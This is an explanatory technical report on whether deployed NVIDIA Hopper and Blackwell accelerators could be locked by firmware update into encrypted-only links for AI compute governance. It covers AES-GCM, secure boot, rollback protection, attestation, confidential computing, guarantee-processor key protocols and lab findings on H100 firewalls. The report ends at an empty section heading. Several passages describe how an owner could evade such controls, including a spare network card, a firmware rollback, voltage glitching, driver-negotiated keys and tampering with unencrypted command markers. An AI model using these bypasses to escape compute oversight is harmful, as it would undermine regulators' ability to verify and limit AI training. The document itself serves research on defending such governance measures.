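# Switching deployed AI accelerators to encrypted-only links by firmware update

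## What an encrypted-only link mode is and why it might be added after sale

An encrypted-only link mode is a proposed setting in which an AI accelerator exchanges workload data only over links that are encrypted and authenticated. An AI accelerator is a chip that does the heavy arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. NVIDIA designs most of the accelerators in use, including graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100, from its Hopper generation, and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation. An accelerator usually takes data and instructions from a host processor, trades intermediate results with neighbouring accelerators, and exchanges further results with other servers over a network. Data normally travels over these links unencrypted.

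The idea of an encrypted-only link mode comes from AI governance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small, auditable security chip, the guarantee processor, that would check whether an accelerator is being used within agreed rules, such as a limit on the computation used for one model. If the guarantee processor held the keys to every link, an owner could not bypass it to send work to the accelerator. Manufacturers could build such a chip into future products. It is less clear whether Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already in data centres could move to an encrypted-only mode through new firmware alone. NVIDIA set at least a partial precedent when it enabled encryption features on the H100 after customers already had the chip.

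### The path of data through an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX H100 server holds two ordinary processors (CPUs), eight GPUs and eight network cards for traffic to other servers, according to NVIDIA's parts list. In a training run, a batch of text starts in the CPU's memory, and the CPU passes it to a GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and the devices around it. On the H100, this link moves up to 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, by NVIDIA's figures. The program running on the CPU also sends a command over PCIe each time it launches code on the GPU.

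The GPUs then divide the work. A large model does not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so each GPU computes a part and the group combines the partial results many times in every step. This traffic runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU link, through switch chips called NVSwitches. According to NVIDIA, every GPU on the eight-GPU H100 board connects to all four switches and can exchange data with any other GPU at 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. That is about seven times the capacity of PCIe.

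Results bound for another server leave the GPU over PCIe and reach a network card, which sends them on at up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. In the Blackwell-based DGX B200, each of the eight network cards is paired with one GPU, according to NVIDIA's manual. NVIDIA says the cards in the newer DGX B300 connect directly to the GPUs over a faster version of PCIe. A network card can also read GPU memory without the CPU's help, which is called direct memory access. The GPU therefore exchanges data over PCIe with both the CPU and the network card, and encrypting its traffic with the CPU does not by itself protect its traffic with the network card. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing simply blocked direct memory access by third-party devices.

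Server boards also have a slower route for maintenance through a management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to control power, read temperatures and install firmware. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) treats this controller as a way for attackers to reach tenants' data unless the GPU blocks it. A strict reading of "any link" includes this route.

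### Authenticated encryption, with one letter as an example

NVIDIA encrypts GPU links with AES-GCM, a method that hides data and detects changes to it. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for this method. It still stands, because NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) came before any draft of a revision.

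The sender supplies a secret key, the data and a number called the initialisation vector, which on these links works as a message counter. The method returns the scrambled data, which is as long as the original, and an authentication tag of up to 128 bits. The receiver uses the same key to run the scrambled data, the tag and the counter value through the reverse procedure, and gets either the original data or an error, which the standard writes as FAIL.

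Computers commonly store the letter H as 01001000. To encrypt a message containing only that letter, AES uses the key and the counter to generate a string of bits, say 10110101, that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender compares the two strings bit by bit, writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and transmits the result, 11111101. The receiver generates the same random-looking string and applies the same rule to recover H. An attacker who knows neither the key nor the letter can still change the message by flipping the last transmitted bit, so that 11111100 arrives and decrypts to 01001001, the letter I. The tag lets the receiver detect this change. It depends on the key and on every bit of the encrypted data, so the tag the receiver calculates no longer matches the one sent with the message, and the result is FAIL.

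The counter prevents an attacker from recording a message and successfully sending it again. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each end of the link keeps its own count and advances it after every message. If a copy of message 7 arrives when the receiver has reached 8, it fails the tag check. The same counter value must never occur twice under one key, a rule Dworkin calls "almost as important as the secrecy of the key". Two messages with the same value would also share the random-looking string, and anyone who combined the two scrambled texts could cancel the string out. Reusing a value also makes forgery possible.

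An encrypted-only mode can use the FAIL result for invalid tags to exclude devices that lack the key. Those devices cannot produce a valid tag, so whoever distributes the keys decides which devices can take part. This works only if the accelerator requires a tag.

### Firmware and the checks around it

NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. GPU makers use the word a little more loosely. An H100 has start-up firmware, the VBIOS, stored on its board. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, traced the start-up of an H100 and found that other firmware, for the processor that manages the GPU from within, comes bundled with NVIDIA's driver and loads when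 the driver starts. This matters for an update after sale because an owner who never installs the new driver never loads the firmware that comes with it.

Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a chip run only firmware signed by its maker. Unchangeable code in the silicon checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece before it can run. On Hopper and Blackwell, hardware also prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. So no government, cloud company or research group could install its own encrypted-only mode on these chips without NVIDIA's signature. An owner who disliked the mode also could not run their own firmware that left the mode out, as long as the check worked.

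However, a signature stays valid after a newer version appears. If firmware version 20 introduced the encrypted-only mode, the owner could remove the mode by reinstalling version 19, because version 19 also has a valid NVIDIA signature and secure boot alone would accept it. Rollback protection prevents this. As Petrie and Aarne define it, the chip stores a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher version number. Once that number is 19, version 19 no longer starts.

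Attestation is a signed report from a chip stating its identity, firmware and settings. Every GPU that supports it has a unique secret key put into its silicon at the factory, and a chain of certificates connects the report's signature to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 report holds 64 measurement records. Each includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and the checker's software compares these with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Attestation lets a distant party learn what state a chip is in, but it does not enforce that state. A GPU with its encryption off can still compute, though it cannot supply a report that a careful checker would accept.

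### Confidential computing and whom it protects

A hospital or bank that rents a GPU places its data on a machine under someone else's control. The operator's administrators could read the data, and so could anyone who took over the software that divides the server among tenants, or a technician with a probe on the PCIe wires. Confidential computing protects the tenant from them. The tenant's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the operator never has. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode (CC mode) extends this protection to the GPU. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on session keys. Data then pass through a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that anyone on the machine can read but that holds only encrypted data. The GPU's copy engine decrypts the data on arrival because the arithmetic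 needs unencrypted numbers. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the protection, as well as denial of service, since an operator can always cut the power.

These roles change when the mode is used for governance. An AI developer may own the GPUs it trains on, which makes it both operator and tenant, and the rules would apply to its conduct. CC mode would give such a developer strong privacy but barely constrain it, because a driver on its own machine would hold the session keys. A guarantee processor would have to hold them instead. The developer's incentive to switch the mode off also becomes the main threat, whereas CC mode lets the operator choose the setting and promises only that the tenant can find out what it is.

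### The way around a guarantee processor

In the most robust of Petrie and Aarne's designs, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component that is the only path into the accelerator for data and instructions. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) explains in an essay on the same proposal that the interlock means a checker does not need to trust the rest of the hardware. This argument depends heavily on there being no other path into the accelerator.

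Suppose the guarantee processor sits in the network card and limits how many servers may join one training run. The card holds the keys, counts the traffic and blocks connections beyond the limit. If the GPU will also exchange unencrypted data over PCIe with other devices, the owner can fit an ordinary network card in a spare slot and send the excess traffic through that. The guarantee processor would then issue an accurate record of a small run while a much larger one was under way. If the GPU accepted only encrypted links, the spare card would be useless because it has no key.

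The risk from a readable link depends on what it can connect to. A readable PCIe link can connect to any device that fits the slot. NVLink inside one server connects a GPU only to its seven neighbours, so leaving it readable may be tolerable under a rule about large clusters. But NVIDIA's description of the H100 board also includes a version whose NVLink extends outside the server to as many as 256 GPUs, and exempting NVLink from encryption would be hard to defend at that scale.

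The main argument for adding this mode to chips already sold is speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that redesigned hardware would take one to four years to reach all leading accelerators, and that the older generation would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, or longer if growth in installed computing power slows. They describe the one-to-four-year figure as a rough estimate. Firmware and software changes are the quickest they list, but these must rely on whatever protection the existing chip has.

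### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Announcements about encrypted GPUs tend not to distinguish four claims: that the chip can encrypt a link, that encryption is on, that the chip rejects unencrypted traffic, and that the owner cannot undo any of this. Similarly, a website may support encrypted connections, and most visitors may use them, while the server still sends the unencrypted page to anyone who requests it.

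Whether a chip can encrypt a link at full speed depends on its hardware. Firmware can turn on an unused encryption engine but cannot add one. Some links already have these engines, which CC mode uses. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink among the encrypted paths in an eight-GPU B200 server. The corresponding eight-GPU mode on Hopper, Protected PCIe, leaves NVLink unencrypted.

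Settings control whether encryption is on. To compare speeds, Asad and Grunseid ran the same B200 server with CC mode on and then off, changing one bit on each GPU and the type of virtual machine. Gu and colleagues report that on the H100 the setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset.

CC mode refuses only some readable traffic. It uses a firewall to keep the host from accessing the GPU's protected memory over PCIe. With the mode off, the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's memory and control registers. An encrypted-only mode would have to refuse readable traffic on every link, including NVLink and network links, and accept only keys from the guarantee processor.

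The remaining claim is that the owner cannot undo the change. NVIDIA had no reason to build that restriction into CC mode, and Asad and Grunseid's experiment depended on being able to undo the change. Secure boot and rollback protection could together keep an owner from returning to firmware that still offered the choice, but only on a chip that had already taken the update, and only if the new firmware ignored the old "off" setting.

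## Design proposals: what a firmware update would have to change

None of the published designs for controlling AI accelerators sets out an encrypted-only update for chips already sold, but two of them cover most of what one would need. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could give link keys to a group of accelerators. Petrie had earlier worked out how an update could stop an existing chip from running without permission. The designers worked from public documents about NVIDIA's chips and did not modify the firmware of an H100 or a B200, so the designs are based on reasoning and estimates.

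### Four ways to modify an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put the checks. The most secure is the accelerator chip or its circuit board. Signals that never leave a chip are hard to tamper with, and if the guarantee processor is part of the same piece of silicon, nobody can divert chips from the factory before the processor is added. But NVIDIA would have to do much of the work, and this option would not cover chips already sold.

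Retrofitting means adding a separately made part to an existing server. A guarantee processor could plug into a spare PCIe slot, or replace the network card or the management controller. This is quicker and depends less on NVIDIA, but an owner can disconnect an added part more easily than a built-in one. Petrie and Aarne would therefore put the hardware in an enclosure that shows whether it has been opened or disables the accelerator if someone breaks in.

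A firmware update reprograms the small processors inside existing hardware. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 of these on each GPU, and one of them, the GPU System Processor, has "full access to everything in the GPU". But outsiders cannot easily check what firmware on a proprietary chip does. An attacker with physical access may also defeat secure boot with a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply timed to the signature check.

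Software on the host CPU is the easiest for third parties to write. Combined with confidential computing, it can produce good evidence of which program ran, but it cannot stop the owner from running a different one. NVIDIA's tracking service for data-centre GPUs has a similar limit. It reports where a GPU is but has no "kill switch", according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*.

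Some researchers would leave the accelerator unchanged and record its traffic from outside, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes. This method yields raw evidence of how a known cluster was used, but other methods are needed to address undeclared computing power.

A firmware update would make existing GPUs refuse unencrypted links, but it cannot provide a separate security chip, so someone would have to add one to each server or adapt a part already there. Alternatively, one of the GPU's internal processors could hold the keys. This would avoid new hardware but give up the independent, auditable chip that was the point of the scheme. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes firmware on current GPUs as the "faster but less secure option".

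### Where the interlock would sit

The interlock could be a block on the accelerator chip, a small chip beside it, part of its memory, or a separate relay on its connections. The closer it sits to the chip's arithmetic units, the more data it must handle. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's memory traffic at about 3,000 gigabytes a second, against 900 for NVLink and 128 for PCIe, counting both directions. Only the separate relay can be added to a finished chip.

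Their preferred relay is the network card. Recent models handle up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second and contain encryption hardware and programmable processors. Buyers can also fit another company's card, as Amazon does in some of its NVIDIA systems. But large cloud companies already use custom cards to manage their networks, and replacing those cards would be costly.

CPU and NVLink traffic bypasses the network card, so the card becomes a true interlock only if the GPU blocks that traffic or accepts it only with keys issued by the guarantee processor. The firmware update would have to add this restriction to the GPU.

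Petrie and Aarne also describe a lighter arrangement, in which the guarantee processor controls the keys and reads data from a buffer while other hardware does the encryption. This suits existing chips better, since a GPU with its own encryption engines would need only a new source of keys.

### How a group of accelerators would get its keys

The protocol for forming an encrypted cluster uses two kinds of cryptography. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only the device's private key can decrypt it. This is slow, so the devices use it only to deliver session keys for AES-GCM, which then protects the bulk of the data. Petrie and Aarne give seven steps:

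1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, identifying each by a unique number.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the devices it will send to.
3. It obtains their public keys. They can come from a local table, or from an outside authority that approves the connections and may limit their bandwidth or duration.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the engine that encrypts its outgoing data.
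5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it receives and can check that the senders also have approval.
7. It loads the approved keys into the engine that decrypts incoming data.

At the third step, an authority could cap a training run at 1,000 accelerators by withholding approval for the 1,001st.

Each sender has one session key for all its recipients, so that it can encrypt data once and send it to many places, as AI training often requires. This also makes it easier to avoid repeating a counter value, since only one device encrypts under each key. However, anyone who breaks into a single recipient can read what its senders transmit and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with their private keys, which would expose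 forgeries but not eavesdropping.

Some switches would also have to change, because they add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through and cannot do this with encrypted numbers. Such a switch would have to decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the result, so it would need keys and a guarantee processor of its own.

### The nearest worked proposal

The closest design for a restriction added by firmware update requires licences rather than encrypted links. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes "offline licensing", under which a chip would stop working unless its owner kept obtaining licences from a regulator. The aim is to make smuggled chips useless. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but a chip that evades the restrictions works as well as any other.

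A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days on a chip running at 2 gigahertz. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence. It checks that the file names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid. It records the serial number and lets the chip run while a meter counts down the cycles. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner cannot replace it without invalidating NVIDIA's signature.

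Petrie concluded that a chip needs secure boot, rollback protection and a small amount of memory that its owner cannot rewrite. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 mentions the first two, and Petrie inferred the third because rollback protection has to store a version number somewhere. Petrie guessed that tens or hundreds of bits of that memory are free, but the actual amount is unknown. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and, at best, deployment within a year to both new and sold chips, but called these rough estimates made without knowledge of the chips' internal design.

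Findings about licence checks do not carry over to an encrypted-only mode, which affects every byte that enters or leaves the chip. A licence check reads one small file every few days and then leaves the chip to run as before. Both, however, start from a chip that does no useful work until someone outside the owner's control approves. Encrypted links are easier in one respect, because session keys are new at each start and take up none of the scarce permanent memory.

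Later work has mostly moved towards new hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy proposal, still recommends firmware for licensing, attestation and location checks, while accepting that these would not be perfectly secure. But Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that firmware mechanisms may have single points of failure, and proposes building thousands of tiny licence-checkers into each future chip. These could not be added to chips that have already been made. Each would control some essential function, such as routing data, and would start with an allowance of zero each time the chip powered on. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that ten thousand would occupy about 0.5% of a chip the size of the H100.

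Two papers show that little of this has been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip-level limits on networking as "speculative" and limits imposed from outside the chip as near-term. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites the view that enforcement mechanisms remain "largely policy proposals rather than buildable microarchitecture".

### What an encrypted-only update would need

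The update would first need start-up code that keeps every link closed to workload data until keys arrive. On the H100, this code would have to be in the VBIOS, since an owner could avoid the firmware that comes with the driver. The VBIOS would need to accept a short list of start-up messages over PCIe and reject everything else, because the rest of the firmware and the key exchange have to arrive that way. Only NVIDIA can confirm whether the VBIOS on a sold chip has that much control over the links.

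The GPU must then agree on keys with the guarantee processor, not with the driver on the host as it does today. It needs a public key to verify that the guarantee processor is genuine, and the new firmware could include one, as it does in the licensing design. Petrie and colleagues also mention pairing each accelerator with a specific security chip. This would make a stolen or cloned guarantee processor less useful, but every failed one would need an authorised replacement.

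The CPU poses a harder problem. In CC mode the driver encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, so it needs the key. If the guarantee processor gave the driver a key, the owner could connect an ordinary network card to the CPU, collect data from other servers and have the driver encrypt it for the GPU. The guarantee processor would not detect this traffic, even though every link to the GPU was encrypted. This route would be slower than a direct connection, but that may not matter much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

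To close this gap, the CPU's data would have to pass through the guarantee processor, which would inspect it, encrypt it and forward it to the GPU. If the guarantee processor were in a network card, this traffic would compete with data from other servers for the same encryption engine and PCIe connection. The GPU would also have to accept encrypted data directly from the card, which CC mode did not allow when Petrie and Aarne wrote. They thought NVIDIA might have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

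The GPU must also reject unencrypted traffic that arrives through its command channel, NVLink, direct access from network cards or the maintenance route. If a link has no encryption engine, the firmware can only disable the link or exempt it. Disabling NVLink on an eight-GPU server would move the GPUs' traffic onto PCIe, which is much slower. Exempting NVLink might be acceptable only where it stays inside one server.

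The harm from losing a key depends on which key is lost. If a GPU loses a session key, it can restart and get another. If a guarantee processor fails, its GPU sits idle until someone installs a replacement that the GPU will trust. If the authority that certifies guarantee processors lost its signing key, no replacement could be certified, and updated GPUs would go out of use as their guarantee processors failed. Petrie considers the same danger for off-switches and recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places and requiring several parties to authorise any use of it. For network outages, Petrie suggests licences that last for days and, as a last resort, carrying licences to the site on a storage device.

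Failures would be routine at scale. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. An operator would want a GPU to fall back to readable links when its guarantee processor stopped responding, but that would let an owner escape the scheme by unplugging the processor.

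Finally, the update must prevent a return to older firmware or to a saved "off" setting. Petrie proposes that owners raise the chip's stored minimum firmware version themselves, then prove by attestation that they have done so. To force later updates as well, Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that specify a minimum firmware version, so a chip running older firmware would stop working when its current licence expires.

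Operators usually recover from a faulty update by reinstalling the previous version. Blocking this would mean that one bad release could disable a whole fleet until NVIDIA issued a fix. Petrie and colleagues left open how a system could recover from a bad update without weakening its security. One idea in their 2024 report is to permanently approve a version with minimal rules, such as a cap on cluster size, so that any chip could always return to it. Petrie and Aarne later pointed out that if someone finds a vulnerability in that version, nobody can patch it without the owner's cooperation.

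They would also like updates to require signatures from several parties, so that no single government or company could change the rules. On existing chips this could only be a partial safeguard, because the code fixed in the silicon checks for NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA could always sign a later version that dropped the requirement.

### One start-up, in order

One example is a DGX B200 server with the update installed and a guarantee processor in each of its eight network cards, one card per GPU. The firmware is version 20, and the minimum version stored in the GPUs has also risen to 20.

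When the power comes on, code in each GPU's silicon checks the VBIOS signature and version. If it found version 19, the boot would stop. Version 20 starts with every link closed to workload data and admits only start-up messages over PCIe. The driver on the CPU then sends the remaining firmware, which can travel unencrypted because the GPU checks its signature and version before running it.

The GPU now sends a random number to its guarantee processor, which signs the number with its private key and returns the signature for the GPU to check. Replaying an old reply would fail because the number changes each time. The GPU in turn sends an attestation report showing that it is a genuine B200 running version 20. The two then agree on a session key, which must be new because the message counters restart from zero.

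The operator has declared a run on 16 GPUs, eight in this server and eight in the next. The guarantee processors compare this number with the limit, obtain approval and exchange keys using the seven-step protocol. Each GPU loads its keys for PCIe, NVLink and network traffic, and opens each link only after loading its key.

The first batch of training text leaves the CPU, passes through the guarantee processor and reaches the GPU encrypted, with a valid tag. If the owner has fitted an ordinary network card in a spare slot, the GPU drops whatever the card sends. At the next reset, the GPU loses its session keys and the sequence begins again.

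### Could the chip keep up with the encryption?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic on an H100 would take about 3% of its computing power, energy or board space. They start from 900 billion bytes a second, counting both directions. That is the right count, since a GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of four operations, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The authentication tag adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. They take the H100's capacity to be 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second:

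900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) = 0.034, or 3.4%

They apply the same method to PCIe and get 0.5%. That result is correct, but the bandwidth in the calculation is misprinted as 3,000 gigabytes a second, which is the figure for the H100's memory and would give 11%. The 128 gigabytes a second they use for PCIe elsewhere gives 0.48%.

The estimate is derived from one in the 2024 report, which assumed 60 operations per byte and left out the authentication tag. Petrie and colleagues attributed the figure of 60 to "Claude and wikipedia" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model). Both versions are labelled "order-of-magnitude".

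The larger problem with the estimate is that its 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second is the rate for the H100's tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers and add up the results. (NVIDIA's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion, which applies when half the entries in a matrix are zero. The estimate uses the ordinary rate, which is half that.) AES mostly looks up bytes in a table, rearranges them and compares bits, and tensor cores have no instructions for those steps. The H100's general integer units would have to do the work, and they manage about 33.5 trillion operations a second, half of the estimate's 67.5 trillion. Good software would need fewer operations because it handles several bytes in each one, but AES would still take up far more than 3% of the chip.

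Measurements of encryption software support the same conclusion. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs for Secure, Policy-Based Access* (2026) describes a program for protecting astronomical catalogues. On the PCIe version of the H100, the authentication step alone ran at 541 gigabits (about 68 gigabytes) a second. At that speed, authenticating one GPU's NVLink traffic would take 13 entire GPUs. The program was not designed for links, and a better-tuned one would be faster. Still, it ran faster on an L40S, which has a much lower matrix rate, so the matrix rate is a poor guide to encryption speed. ULAKBIM's course notes, *Encryption Performance of AES on GPUs*, report 4,215 gigabits (about 527 gigabytes) a second on an RTX 4090 gaming card. That is still well short of NVLink's 900 gigabytes a second, and it excludes computing the authentication tag.

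The underlying reason, according to CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, is that current GPUs have no AES instruction for programs to use, so encryption competes with the application for computing power and memory. The AES engine that the H100 uses for PCIe is separate hardware attached to its data-moving unit. Synopsys, which sells chip designs, offers a purpose-built AES-GCM circuit that handles up to 2 terabits (250 gigabytes) a second, so four would cover NVLink. The 3% figure is best read as a guess at the overhead such circuits might add in a future chip. It is not evidence that an update could add NVLink encryption to a chip that lacks them.

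Petrie and Aarne mention two alternatives to the circuits, one of which is to change the programs that run on the GPU so that they encrypt data themselves. That would bring back the slow speeds, and the owner's programs would handle the keys. Any program that skipped the encryption would also still send readable data over the link.

The other option is to authenticate only a random sample of the traffic. The sender attaches what looks like a tag to every block of data, but only some tags are real, and the receiver checks a secret selection of those. If the receiver checks 1 block in 100, someone who forges 100 blocks has a 37% chance of escaping notice. For 1,000 blocks, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Sampling could therefore keep a device without keys from taking much part in a training run, with a small fraction of the computation needed to authenticate every block. But the data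 would remain readable, so this would not be an encrypted-only mode, and Petrie and Aarne warn that its security is much harder to reason about. It also needs a circuit that can examine blocks as they cross NVLink and halt the link when a tag is wrong. Firmware can't add that circuit, so the chip must already have one.

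## Manufacturer documents and laboratory examination: which chips have the hardware

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs contain circuits that encrypt traffic to and from the CPU, but only Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA has not published a full description of the security hardware in either generation, so the evidence comes from its white papers, release notes and forum answers, and from one laboratory study of an H100. Some of NVIDIA's statements contradict each other, mostly about NVLink on Hopper and about the racks built around its Grace CPU.

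### Encryption circuits and firewalls on Hopper

Gu and colleagues worked out that CC mode on an H100 relies on three small processors and a set of copy engines. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the signatures on firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. A security processor called SEC2 sets up protected memory and signs attestation reports. The copy engines move bulk data in and out of GPU memory. Both the copy engines and the GPU System Processor have AES circuits that can encrypt and decrypt data. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it.

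In CC mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region, and a small remainder stays open to the rest of the machine. One firewall keeps the host from reading the protected region over PCIe, and another keeps neighbouring GPUs from reading it over NVLink.

If a program tries to write a model's weights from protected memory to an address in unprotected memory, the memory hardware blocks the write and reports a fault. If the program uses a copy engine instead, the transfer goes through, but the data arrives encrypted.

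This is close to what an encrypted-only mode would need on PCIe. Hopper's silicon can already stop readable workload data from crossing that link, so an update would have to make this state compulsory and change who holds the keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe several features that NVIDIA added to the silicon for this purpose, so firmware alone could not do the same for much older chips. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, had enough of the hardware for only a partial version.

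CC mode closes most other routes into the chip instead of encrypting them. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list GPUDirect RDMA, the company's form of direct memory access for network cards, as incompatible with CC mode on both Hopper and Blackwell. Data for another server must therefore go through the confidential virtual machine on the CPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also limits the management controller to anonymous health readings and disables JTAG, a debugging port.

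The factory-set secret key that attestation relies on is stored in fuses on the chip, and Gu and colleagues report that only SEC2 can read it. At start-up, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the attestation reports. The signature therefore depends on both the individual chip and the firmware it loaded. An authority that approved GPUs for a cluster could use these signatures to identify them without changing the hardware.

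### Session keys and the CPU requirement

The GPU and the driver in the confidential virtual machine establish their session keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and setting up a secure channel to it.

The negotiation includes a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a link that others can read. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, both sides start from the public values 5 and 23. The driver generates a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder from dividing 5^6 by 23, which is 8. The GPU generates its own secret number, 15, and sends the remainder from dividing 5^15 by 23, which is 19. The driver then raises 19 to the power of 6, the GPU raises 8 to the power of 15, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is the shared secret. Someone watching the link sees 5,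 23, 8 and 19, but could not feasibly work out the secret from them if the numbers were realistically large.

On the H100, the two sides derive 44 session keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues found that 32 of these belong to eight copy engines, each with separate keys for incoming and outgoing data and for two levels of software privilege. Another six protect exchanges with the GPU System Processor, and the remaining six protect exchanges with SEC2.

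The driver's copy of the keys is stored in the CPU's memory, so NVIDIA requires a CPU that can hide a virtual machine's memory from the operator, through Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). For AMD, it recommends the newer SEV-SNP version, which also protects the memory against tampering.

Some servers have suitable GPUs but not a suitable CPU. In the announcement of its eight-GPU Hopper mode, NVIDIA lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's fifth- and sixth-generation Xeons. NVIDIA does not list the fourth-generation Xeon, which it used in its own DGX H100. That server's GPUs have the necessary circuits, but there is no supported way to use them in this mode.

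However, the CPU requirement exists to protect a tenant from the operator, and the AES circuits do not depend on it. If a guarantee processor negotiated the keys, they would no longer be in CPU memory, and an older CPU might be good enough. NVIDIA would still have to change the GPU's firmware. In the start-up sequence that Gu and colleagues traced, software on the CPU checks the GPU's certificates, but they describe no step in which the GPU checks the driver's identity. An encrypted-only mode needs that check, because without it an owner's driver could negotiate keys in place of the guarantee processor.

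NVIDIA has recently made confidential computing less dependent on virtual machines. Its "Confidential Bare-Metal" option lets an AI lab run its model on a dedicated server that the lab operates and verifies itself, with the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA's description does not specify which links this option encrypts or who holds the keys.

### What outside researchers found in an H100

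Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s and two AMD CPUs, and assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. They could not read the firmware running inside the GPU, so they recorded what passed between it and the surrounding software. They added logging to the part of the driver whose source code NVIDIA publishes. To observe the closed parts, they replaced the encryption library with a modified version that recorded each call. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which contain more detail than its white papers but describe the designs in broad legal terms.

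One experiment tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to configure the chip. The host reaches them through a 16-megabyte window on PCIe. The researchers read the whole window four bytes at a time, first with CC mode off and then with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads. With CC mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero.

With CC mode on, the number of locations that returned a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is a better measure of the firewall's effect than the one Gu and colleagues give in their conference slides, where they report that it hides 99.78% of control registers. Their figure somewhat overstates the effect, because about 80% of the reads had already returned errors with CC mode off. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the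 remaining 1,042 would help someone interfere with the mode.

The researchers also traced six routes that data takes between the CPU and the GPU. Where they could observe the traffic, encryption covered the bulk data and the contents of most commands, but not all the accompanying information. For example, the driver queues encrypted commands for the GPU System Processor, but the markers showing which command comes next are readable. An attacker who controls the host could alter these markers so that the GPU repeats, skips or reorders commands. The signals SEC2 sends when it finishes a task also cross the link unprotected, because SEC2 cannot encrypt.

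These gaps matter more for a tenant's privacy than for governance, because markers and completion signals carry far too little data to feed a training run. An encrypted-only mode could leave these gaps in place if it only had to cover workload data. If it had to cover every bit on the link, NVIDIA would have to rewrite parts of its driver and firmware.

The researchers could not see how CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, protects users' data, because the relevant parts are closed source. They could only infer it from the keys CUDA requested and the encryption calls it made. They also could not determine whether the Foundation Security Processor or SEC2 switches on confidential computing (CC) mode, because NVIDIA's own accounts differ. They could not test GPU-to-GPU traffic because their server did not support CC mode with several GPUs. The study is good evidence that an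 H100 can encrypt its traffic with the CPU, but whether new firmware could lock the chip in that state depends on code that only NVIDIA can read.

### NVLink on Hopper and Blackwell

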